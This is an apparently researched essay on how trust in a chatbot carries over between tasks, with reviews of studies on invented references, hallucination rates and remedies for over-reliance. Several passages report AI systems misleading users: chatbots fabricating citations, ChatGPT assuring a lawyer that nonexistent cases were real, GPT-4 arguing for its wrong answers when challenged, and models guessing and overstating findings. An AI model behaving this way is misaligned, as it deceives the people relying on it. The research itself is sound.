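*f* is the model and *x* is a question. *t* is 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is the share of the questions people ask that model that are *x*. Σ means adding up the results for all questions. On a benchmark the shares are the same for every model, but in use they depend on what people believe about each one. A model can therefore do badly because people ask it questions it can't answer.

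Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The simpler model can do nothing else. The more capable one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Users soon find that the simpler model can only do arithmetic, so they ask it nothing else and always get correct answers. They see the more capable model succeed at arithmetic and conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, only two thirds of its answers are correct.

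Vafa and colleagues prove that a more capable model can do worse in use than a simpler one, even if it can answer everything the simpler one can. This is possible for any such pair of models, unless one of them gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows only that some choice of questions would produce this result, so experiments are needed to find out whether people choose questions that way.

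The survey collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including law, literature, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

For most pairs of questions chosen at random, seeing the AI's answer to one didn't change people's expectations for the other at all. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs that would. It predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would lower expectations for a question about metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television sitcom would not change expectations about arithmetic. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people draw more inferences from one subject to another when they think the two require related abilities, as with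 mathematics and physics, than they do between mathematics and literature.

This is evidence against the poetry lover's jump from poems to references, since the two seem at least as far apart as mathematics and literature. But participants saw only one answer before revising, so a small effect would be easy to miss. With a weight of one tenth, one good poem raises trust in literature searches from .50 to .52, which most people would report as no change, but forty good poems raise it to .83.

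### Did people misjudge the largest models most?

Vafa and colleagues also reported that people were overconfident about the largest models where mistakes were costly. They compared people's expectations, as estimated by their program, with the actual answers of eight models. Each answer received a score:

score = *y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *b* is the person's belief that the answer will be correct, and *α* is how much a wrong answer matters compared with a right one. With *α* = 1, the score suits someone who relies on a model when they are more than 50 percent sure it will be correct. With *α* = 99, it suits someone who needs to be 99 percent sure. The researchers scaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

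At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models (.569) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the worst (.466). At the 99 percent threshold, Alpaca scored slightly higher than GPT-4 (.392 to .379).

That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. The gap is about one percentage point, and each score comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. At such a high threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong. The scaling cancels out almost all of GPT-4's advantage from making fewer mistakes. People's average belief in the wrong answers was a little over 60 percent for both models, so they seem to have been about equally overconfident about the errors of each.

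These results also involve models from 2023 and earlier, and people who had much less experience with chatbots than people do now. The problem can persist with newer models, because it depends on whether errors occur where people expect them.

### Three tasks with one assistant

More recent work comes closer to the poetry example by having people use one assistant for several tasks. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people in the United States used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers set the assistant to be right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel and 90 percent on pictures.

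Participants did ten items of each task, with the tasks in random order. For each item, they chose to answer it themselves or leave it to the AI, then saw the correct answer. They also repeatedly estimated how likely the AI was to get the next item right.

People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry their beliefs from task to task. But the same pattern would appear if some people rated AI highly before and after every task, without inferring anything from one task to the next.

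The paper's appendix makes this second explanation more plausible. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the link shrank to 0.4 points for every 10 and could easily have been due to chance. However, each person changed tasks only twice, so the comparison is imprecise.

The effect of the AI's actual accuracy is a better test, because the tasks came in random order, so enthusiasts could not choose which came first. People who had just seen the AI get 90 percent right began the next task about 5 points more optimistic than people who had seen it get 30 percent right, so only a little trust carried over. By comparison, each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with an estimate about 8 points higher.

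Ten items are a short history, and months of good poems might have a larger effect. Within each task, participants revised their estimates only about half as much as they should have under probability theory. Someone who brings too much trust to a new task may therefore be slow to lose it, even when told the correct answer every time.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust as irrational, because they hold that a rational user would start afresh with each task. This is too strict when the same system does all three tasks, and it is more useful to ask whether people carry over too much trust.

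### Do people treat an AI's abilities as one?

People could carry over too much trust if they overestimated how closely an AI's abilities on different tasks are related. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people did overestimate this in an experiment with 203 participants. They answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI. The researchers had matched the AI and human partners so that they did about equally well on each topic.

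Participants distinguished between topics, but they expected an AI's scores to be more alike across topics than a person's. After one round with a weak AI, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. They seemed to keep a separate estimate for each topic but let results in one topic affect their estimates for the others. This pattern persisted among people who learned the real scores after every set, and their estimates for each topic still hadn't reached the AI's true level by the end.

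Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 32 people to watch a household robot attempt two tasks, such as picking up a bottle of soda and a plastic cup. The robot either succeeded at both or failed at both. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it to do these tasks and others they hadn't watched. The researchers also ran a similar experiment with a simulated self-driving car.

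People's trust in the household robot depended strongly on the kind of task. On average, their trust ratings for the task they had watched differed by 0.28 points from their ratings for an unseen task of the same kind, such as picking up a different object, and by 1.78 points from their ratings for a different kind of task, such as finding the way to a door. Watching the robot also changed their trust in it more for similar tasks than for different ones.

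Soh and colleagues also claim that trust transferred even to the different kind of task, because those ratings changed too. This evidence is poor because they measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. A person who wavered between 4 and 5 for no reason would count as having transferred trust, so random wavering alone would produce an average above zero.

Research on automation has found that people pool their trust more than this. In *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, Keller and Rice (2010) gave people in a flight simulation several automated aids that differed in reliability. Participants largely trusted the aids as if they were one system. People are probably more likely to do this with aids on the same display than with poems and references, although a chatbot presents everything through the same text box.

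Students seem to vary their trust in AI somewhat by task. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, they trusted ChatGPT more for coding and summarising than for finding references. But lower trust can still be too high, for example if a student expects six in ten references to be correct and only four are.

### Hard and easy tasks

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge a machine by what humans find difficult, which could explain why trust in an AI's poems might carry over to its references in particular. A person who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add two numbers, so someone who reasons about AI in the same way will expect success at a hard task to guarantee success at an easy one.

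A chatbot's ability to write an excellent poem is weak evidence that it can give an accurate reference, because it may produce the reference without looking anything up. People might expect the reference to be the easier task because most of them find it hard to write an excellent poem but easy to copy an author, title and journal from a library catalogue.

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 mathematics problems from an international school test to study whether people judge ChatGPT by what humans find hard. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 percent of the problems, and people solved 67 percent. The problems that people found hardest were no harder than the rest for ChatGPT. Participants still expected it to do worse on them, though difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected their predictions of another person's answers. They raised their expectations of ChatGPT more after seeing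 it solve a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, then learned whether the one they chose had got it right.

| | Humans correct | AI correct |
|---|---|---|
| Problems easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems hard for people | 23% | 66% |

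The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. After 60 choices, 34 percent of participants still preferred the AI for both if it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15 percent if the researchers described it as a "black box". The share who found the best policy was 55 percent with the chatbot version and 73 percent with the "black box" description.

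This is some of the best evidence that success at one task leads people to use an AI for another task that it does less well. Some participants may not have noticed the AI's 12-point disadvantage on easy problems, since they saw only the results of the option they picked. But that doesn't readily explain why the description made such a difference when the success rates were the same.

Soh and colleagues found something similar with household robots. After people watched a robot succeed at a task, their trust carried over more readily to tasks they considered easier than to harder ones. If chatbot users reason the same way, and think giving references is easier than writing poems, then a good poem should raise their trust in a chatbot's references more than a good reference would raise their trust in its poems.

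### The halo effect

Trust could also spread without any reasoning about ability, through the halo effect, which is the tendency to let one good quality influence how we judge someone's other qualities. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched one of two interviews with the same college lecturer, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Those who saw the warm interview found his accent and appearance more attractive.

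Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that the halo effect helps explain trust in chatbots, because people who find a chatbot fluent or polite may assume that it is also accurate. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that a system that does so many things can create "an illusion of universal competence". Neither paper reports an experiment on whether trust carries over from one task to another.

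In the model, a user with one record expects good references but can still recognise a bad one, whereas a halo could make the bad reference itself look better. A halo also wouldn't require 40 poems, since a fluent introduction to the reading list might be enough. In that case, the user would over-trust the references without carrying over any trust from an earlier task.

### When one failure spreads

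Carry-over can lower trust as well, as it does for the disappointed researcher who avoids a chatbot altogether because its references were bad.

One algorithm's failure sometimes lowers people's trust in another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies in which 3,724 participants were told about mistakes by algorithms or humans in government work, such as deciding who receives benefits. People who learned that one algorithm had failed became more inclined to expect failure from a different algorithm. People who learned of a human official's mistake generalised less to other officials.

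Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI systems are all much alike. That belief is often mistaken, since different agencies buy or build their systems separately. A similar belief about a single chatbot's tasks would be less mistaken, because the same underlying model may write both the poems and the references. But the studies concern transfer between systems, so they don't measure how much people generalize from a failure on one task to the same system's other tasks.

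The kind of failure matters too. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents mistakes made by a real parenting-advice chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but some were closer to what a sensible person might have said. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust. Offered a link to either the chatbot or parenting articles, 39 percent of them chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of those who saw understandable mistakes. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the strange mistakes led parents to underestimate its other answers. A wholly invented paper may therefore damage trust in a chatbot's other work much more than a reference with the wrong year.

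Failures on one task may also affect expectations about other tasks more readily than successes do. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, wrong answers changed people's expectations more often than right ones did. The poetry example depends on trust carrying over after success, so studies of how distrust carries over support it only indirectly.

### Tasks outside the system's competence

In the best-known experiment on a task that an AI does badly, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023) by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 758 management consultants worked on realistic business problems. The title refers to the uneven limits of AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) explains that GPT-4 did well at some tasks but poorly at others that seemed similar.

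Some consultants developed ideas for a new product, and those who used GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results than those who didn't. Others advised a company using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed this problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, because the interviews contained details that changed the meaning of the figures. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

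The consultants were skilled and could solve the problem themselves, so this is strong evidence of over-reliance. But it doesn't show that trust carried over from one task to another, because each consultant used GPT-4 for only one of the two kinds of work. To test that, the researchers would have needed to start some consultants on the product ideas, where GPT-4 excelled, and see whether they then followed its bad advice on the business problem more often.

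*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a follow-up by Randazzo and colleagues (2025), examined what happened when consultants tried to check GPT-4's work. When the consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 often produced more arguments for it instead of correcting it. A user who starts out trusting a chatbot too much may therefore continue to do so even after a reasonable attempt to check its work, if they check by asking the same chatbot.

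OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 system card (2023), a document about the model's risks, that false statements can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust a model that gives them correct information on subjects they know. That trust may carry over to subjects they don't know, where they are least able to spot a mistake.

A more accurate model can do more harm than good if people check its answers much less. Suppose users catch every mistake in the answers they check. If an older model gets 30 answers in 100 wrong and users check nine in ten, they miss about three mistakes. If a newer model gets only 10 in 100 wrong but users check just half its answers, they miss about five. If they check eight in ten, they miss about two. The system card includes no measurements of this kind, and the score that Vafa and colleagues used can't replace them because it largely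 leaves out how many mistakes each model makes.

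## What goes wrong when people rely on chatbots for scientific literature?

Readers can judge a poem by reading it, but to judge a reference they have to check that the work exists and says what the chatbot claims. When a chatbot fails to fix code, the bug remains, but a student who receives a false reference gets no such signal. Tom, a computer science student interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, trusted ChatGPT to fix faulty code for this reason: "either it gets it right or I still have the bug".

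The poetry lover's story also assumes that the chatbot writes good poems and gives bad references. Both were fair assumptions in 2023, but some chatbots no longer give bad references.

### How readers rate AI poems

In the best-known study of AI poems, Porter and Machery (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, and kept the first five it produced for each. Participants who tried to tell the imitations from real poems by the same poet were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Other participants rated poems from 1 to 7 on fourteen qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the data and found average ratings of 5.30 for the AI poems and 4.18 for the human ones.

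"Excellent" may still be too strong for these poems. About 90 percent of the participants read poetry a few times a year at most. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, read all fifty AI poems and found almost no original thoughts or phrases. Nearly all used four-line stanzas with simple rhymes, so a rule based only on a poem's form could separate AI poems from human ones with about 88 percent accuracy. But Davis agrees with Porter and Machery that readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and he thinks that preference may be reasonable. For example, someone who wants a cheerful poem for a birthday card can judge well whether a poem meets that need.

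Later studies also found that readers can't tell AI poetry from human poetry. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, cut Czech poems short and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza. Their 126 readers guessed correctly 45.8 percent of the time and liked the AI's stanzas at least as much as the originals. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 readers thought a human had written 54 percent of the human poems and 52 percent of the AI ones. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) reports largely similar ratings for human and AI haiku.

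These readers did not know which poems came from an AI, but someone who asks a chatbot for a poem knows where it came from. That probably makes them admire the chatbot's work somewhat less, since the Czech readers gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed an AI had written.

A poem can also have a fault that reading it won't reveal. Davis found that one of ChatGPT's "Chaucer" poems consists of lines from the *Canterbury Tales*, and that one of its "Dickinson" poems opens with a stanza Dickinson wrote. A reader who didn't recognise them would credit ChatGPT with writing both. The poetry lover may therefore overestimate the chatbot even at poems, although this does little harm if the poem is for a birthday card.

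### Three faults in a reference

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether coffee prevents dementia. The chatbot might cite a paper that does not exist, or a real paper about coffee and sleep that does not support its claim about dementia. It might also cite a real study in which coffee drinkers had slightly less dementia, and present this as proof that coffee prevents the disease.

The invented paper is the easiest of these errors to catch, because a search for the title usually shows whether it exists. To notice that a paper is about sleep, the user has to read at least its abstract, and to notice the overstatement they may need to know how the study worked. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division of labour for medical journals in *Citation integrity in the AI era*. Software can do most of the checking that a reference exists and has the right details, but a person should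 judge whether the work supports the specific claim.

Most of the research concerns invented works, probably because they are also the easiest fault to count.

### Chatbots that answer from memory

A chatbot that does not search writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by producing words that are likely to go together. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the typical result as real authors' names combined with a plausible title and a prestigious journal or conference.

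Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, measured how often early versions of ChatGPT invented references. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 84 short papers on typical first-year essay subjects, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge, and then searched for all 636 references. The free GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its references, and GPT-4, which required a subscription, 18 percent. Many of the real references had a wrong year, page number or other detail. Only about 26 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 62 percent of GPT-4's were both real and free of such errors.

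The invented references looked credible. Nearly all the invented articles were attributed to real journals, and their references were formatted no worse than the real ones.

Two years later, GPT-4o still invented 35 of the 176 references it gave in reviews of research on mental disorders, according to *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. Most of the invented references came with a DOI, a code meant to lead to one publication. Of these DOIs, 64 percent led to a real article on an unrelated subject, so a user who checked only that the link worked would have found nothing wrong.

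Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test. They asked 13 models, including several leading systems in 2025, for lists of 10 to 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science.

| Study | Model | Share of references invented |
|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 18% |
| *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* | GPT-4o | 20% |
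| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | Hunyuan A13B | 95% |

The GPT-4 and GPT-5 results in this table come from studies with different tasks and scoring, so they don't show that GPT-5 was worse at references. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five references on a broad subject, whereas Xu and colleagues demanded a fixed number in fields that were sometimes narrow. A model is more likely to invent references when it can't produce enough real ones. Xu and colleagues also scored more strictly. They counted a reference as invented if they found no title that matched it closely enough, whereas Walters and Wilder counted a slightly wrong title as an error in a real reference.

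The models were much more likely to invent references to recent work. They invented about 28 percent of the references they dated to 2000 and almost 99 percent of those they dated to 2025. A model that answers without searching has no information about papers published after its training, so it does worst when users ask for the latest research.

The share of invented references also varied greatly by subject. DeepSeek invented under 3 percent of its references in computer vision, but more than half in the category for miscellaneous computer science. GPT-4o invented 6 percent of its references on depression and almost 30 percent of those on binge eating or body dysmorphic disorder, which have been studied less. So a user could come to over-trust a chatbot's references in one subject because its references in another were reliable. Someone who checked forty of DeepSeek's references on computer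 vision would expect to find about one invented, and might reasonably stop checking before moving on to a subject where more than half are invented.

### Chatbots that search

Most chatbots can now search the web for references instead of relying on memory. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on search, but they used the models through another company's service and warn that the search setting may not have activated the models' full search tools.

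In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten AI systems with web search cited in answer to research questions. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By that standard, the systems invented between 3 and 13 percent of their links. The true figures could be lower, because the archive has never saved some real pages.

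Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the worst result. Its reports cited 113 links on average, and about 15 of those (about 13 percent) had apparently never existed, so a long list of sources is no sign that the sources are good. The rate for OpenAI's deep research system was much lower, at 3.5 percent.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works, and let them correct their own answers. The share of links the tool identified as broken fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, often because websites block automated visitors. The researchers examined a sample of these and found that about one in nine were broken, so the real share of broken links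 was probably a few percent.

A chatbot that searches the web and tests its links will therefore seldom send anyone to a page that doesn't exist. On invented sources, the example of the poetry lover is out of date for such a chatbot, but it is still accurate for one that answers from memory. Some users may not know which kind of answer they are getting. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so the percentages may no longer hold.

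### Real sources and false claims

A working link does not show that the page supports the claim. Jung and colleagues describe a study in which ChatGPT-4 and a later model, o1, wrote manuscripts about medical training. About 60 percent of the references were accurate, but only 22 percent of the citations in the text were highly relevant to the claims they were meant to support. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) mentions an earlier benchmark on which even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers. It adds that a model connected to a publication database can still copy details incorrectly.

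There is also evidence that chatbots overstate research findings. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). Models often turned a finding about the people in a study into a claim about people in general. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human writers.

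All these results come from models that companies have since replaced, and current models may do better. But search and link checking can't be expected to fix either fault, because a chatbot can find the right paper and still misreport it. A user who clicks on a few links, finds real papers and stops checking has only ruled out invented references, which the best systems have nearly eliminated.

### Guessing and easy questions

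Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, tests how often AI models guess at factual questions instead of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

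Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, a model with a rate of 59 percent will give about 12 wrong answers and admit ignorance 8 times, while one with a rate of 4 percent will give about one wrong answer and admit ignorance 19 times. A user can therefore believe almost anything the second model asserts. These rates don't show how often each model is wrong overall, because a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess. They also concern facts in general, and a chatbot with a search tool may look up a reference it doesn't remember. But the habit of guessing produces invented references, and some of the strongest current models still have it.

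Current models are very reliable on easy questions, though not perfectly consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and other researchers at Google, contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question.

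One correct answer is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a chatbot will answer even a nearly identical question correctly. This matters less for references than for images, because 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

### Invented references in research papers

Invented references are appearing in the scientific literature in growing numbers. In a 2026 study in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues searched almost 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 was affected in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. It also describes an audit by Zhao and colleagues, who estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 in four collections that included fields outside biomedicine. Both audits covered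 about 2.5 million papers, so the total seems to depend heavily on which papers researchers examine and how they count.

Even at the rate the *Lancet* audit found for early 2026, 276 of every 277 biomedical papers contained no invented references. Models that answer from memory invent at least a tenth of their references, so most authors must be checking the references chatbots give them, using chatbots that search, or finding references another way.

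Even AI researchers have made the same mistake. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, found in 53 papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) identifies 13 invented references in 50 survey papers about AI, 11 of them in two of the papers.

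In *Testing Our Foundations*, Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026) checked the literature on computing education and confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. The number at the field's SIGCSE conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

But people were getting references wrong long before chatbots. Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and found that 604 contained a reference that was untraceable or seriously wrong. The share was between 0.76 and 0.98 percent in every year from 2020 to 2024, although ChatGPT did not appear until the end of 2022. It rose to 1.61 percent in 2025. The researchers traced one wrong title, which appeared in 16 papers, to a website whose "cite" button supplies it, and the people who cited it probably trusted the button.

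### Was earlier good experience the cause?

An invented reference in a published paper shows that someone failed to check it, but not why. Jung and colleagues point out that the *Lancet* audit can't distinguish careless use of AI from deliberate misconduct or the work of paper mills (businesses that sell fake research). The other audits also examined papers and didn't include surveys of the authors about what they had expected from a chatbot.

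Invented references cluster in a few papers, but the authors may still have checked some of their citations. One of the AI survey papers had 336 references, seven of them invented. An author who looked up twenty at random would have had only about a one in three chance of finding a false one. An author who found none might have trusted the rest because those twenty were real, which is close to the poetry lover's mistake but within a single bibliography.

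Many researchers know that chatbots invent references, but they don't always check their sources. Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, mostly in computer science. Of those who used AI, 41 percent reported seeing invented references "often" or "very often" when they asked a chatbot for sources. Most respondents considered invented references a major problem or worse. Yet 41.5 percent admitted to copying reference details from the internet without checking them, and 17 percent of the AI users had cited a paper that an AI suggested without reading it in full.

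When someone who often sees a chatbot invent references still lets one through, the cause is probably haste or the effort of checking rather than over-trust in the chatbot. Trust in other people may also contribute. A co-author may assume that whoever compiled the bibliography has checked it, and three quarters of the 30 respondents who reviewed papers said they did not check references thoroughly.

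Ignorance of ChatGPT's flaws does seem to explain the best-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca*. In 2023, a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Schwartz told the court that he had never used ChatGPT for legal research before and had not known that it could give false information. If so, earlier success with legal research can't have misled him, although he may have had good results with other tasks.

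Asking a chatbot whether a reference is valid is a poor way to check it. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models whether each of 100 references was valid, the models were right only 38 percent of the time on average, which is worse than random guessing.

Courts have dealt with hundreds of similar filings since then. Ignorance is a less convincing excuse as these cases become better known, but a lawyer with a deadline has the same reasons to skip a check as a researcher does.

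### Trust after fifteen minutes

People can also trust an AI's account of the literature before they have used the AI much. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people, mostly researchers and students in software engineering, tried a literature review tool that drafts research questions, finds papers and writes a report. The user must approve the tool's work at each stage before it moves on to the next. After about 15 minutes, participants rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

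Of the 63 participants, 22 (34.9 percent) rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5. Another 22 chose the midpoint, and 19 reported low trust. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to trust it more (a correlation of .30).

Fifteen minutes is too little time for anyone to learn how accurate a literature review tool is, so this trust can't have come from a long record of good results with it. It may have come from experience with other chatbots, a generally favourable view of AI, or the tool's convenience. Participants rated the tool's ease of use well above their trust in its unchecked output.

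Islam and colleagues did not measure how accurate the summaries were or observe whether anyone skipped a check, so the study does not show that these people trusted the tool too much. Some participants may have taken "additional" checking to mean checks beyond the approvals that the tool already required. But those approvals may be a weak safeguard, since a user can give each one with a single click.

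### Students who used ChatGPT

The 115 students in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* were much more wary of references. They rated their trust in ChatGPT for eleven tasks from 1 to 5, and finding sources came last, at 2.19. Entertainment, the category closest to poems, was almost as low at 2.22, so on average these students had little trust in ChatGPT for either.

Trust in ChatGPT's sources nevertheless correlated more strongly with overall trust in ChatGPT (.31) than trust in any other task did. The researchers take this as a sign that students mistake confident answers for accurate ones. A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone knows references are a weak point, so the few who trust even those probably trust ChatGPT in general. The correlation is also modest, and the difference between it and the next highest, .24 for problem-solving, could easily be due to chance.

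Of the four students interviewed, a biomedical AI postgraduate given the pseudonym Ishaan most resembles the user in the example. He began to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but over time he started looking up its references, found that they did not exist, and "realised I can't trust it for more complex situations".

Ishaan's trust in ChatGPT grew from good results, as the example predicts, though on a task much closer to references than poetry is. When he checked and found errors, he took them seriously and began to doubt ChatGPT on other complex work as well, including specialised searches for information. He still trusted it to correct grammar and to summarise.

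## What helps users doubt an AI system where it is weak?

Ishaan learned to doubt ChatGPT's references by checking them. Many users never check, so researchers have tested ways to make people more careful. A good remedy has to reduce reliance on wrong answers without making people reject right ones.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 references, of which 80 are real and 20 are invented. The user can use or reject each one, so there are four possible outcomes.

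| What the user does | Real, used | Real, rejected (under-reliance) | Invented, used (over-reliance) | Invented, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses everything | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects half at random | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Looks up every reference | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The user who rejects half of the references has cut over-reliance from 20 invented references accepted to 10, but has also rejected 40 real ones. One in five of the remaining references is still invented, so trusting the chatbot less has not made this user any better at telling real references from invented ones.

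A user who looks everything up shows what researchers call "appropriate reliance". Peters points out that this aim is problematic because a person who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would know enough to do without the AI. The problem is less serious for references, because looking up a paper is much easier than finding it in the first place. For a medical diagnosis there may be no such easy check, and a remedy can only make people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad.

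### Healthy distrust

In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that distrust of an AI can be justified and even desirable. They focus mainly on how organisations use AI. If a health insurer uses an AI to predict illness and raises premiums accordingly, customers have reason to distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer gains by overestimating their risk.

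The poetry lover has no such conflict of interest with a chatbot. But Paaßen and colleagues also apply the idea to competence. They consider it appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and to distrust it with others. This is hard with chatbots because it is unclear where their competence ends.

Distrust has some benefits. Paaßen and colleagues describe experiments in which distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations, where routine strategies work badly. But they also cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo, who calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword". It makes people more alert to false information, but it also leads them to disbelieve true information, like the user who throws away 40 real references.

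Mayo recommends pausing before accepting or rejecting a statement, and caring mainly about whether it is accurate. This helps only people who already know something about the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar field may care about accuracy and still not know which references look wrong.

Paaßen and colleagues argue more generally that to distrust one thing, a person has to trust another. A doctor can doubt an AI's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience, and a student can doubt a reference because he trusts the library catalogue. People without such an alternative have little basis for healthy distrust. Others have a basis but can't act on it, for example because their employer requires them to follow the system.

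When users don't doubt an AI system, institutions can sometimes check its output instead. Peters mentions financial audits and peer review as examples of distrust built into a system, which makes the system easier to trust. Similarly, a journal that looks up every reference protects its readers even if an author trusts a chatbot completely.

### Letting people see failures

Letting people see a system fail can teach them where it is weak. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tried this with 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Whenever a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, and the students could check it against the system's readings before accepting it.

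The researchers warned all the students that the aid could make mistakes and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before getting one wrong. Half of the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed the wrong diagnosis: no earlier failure | Followed the wrong diagnosis: earlier failure |
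|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
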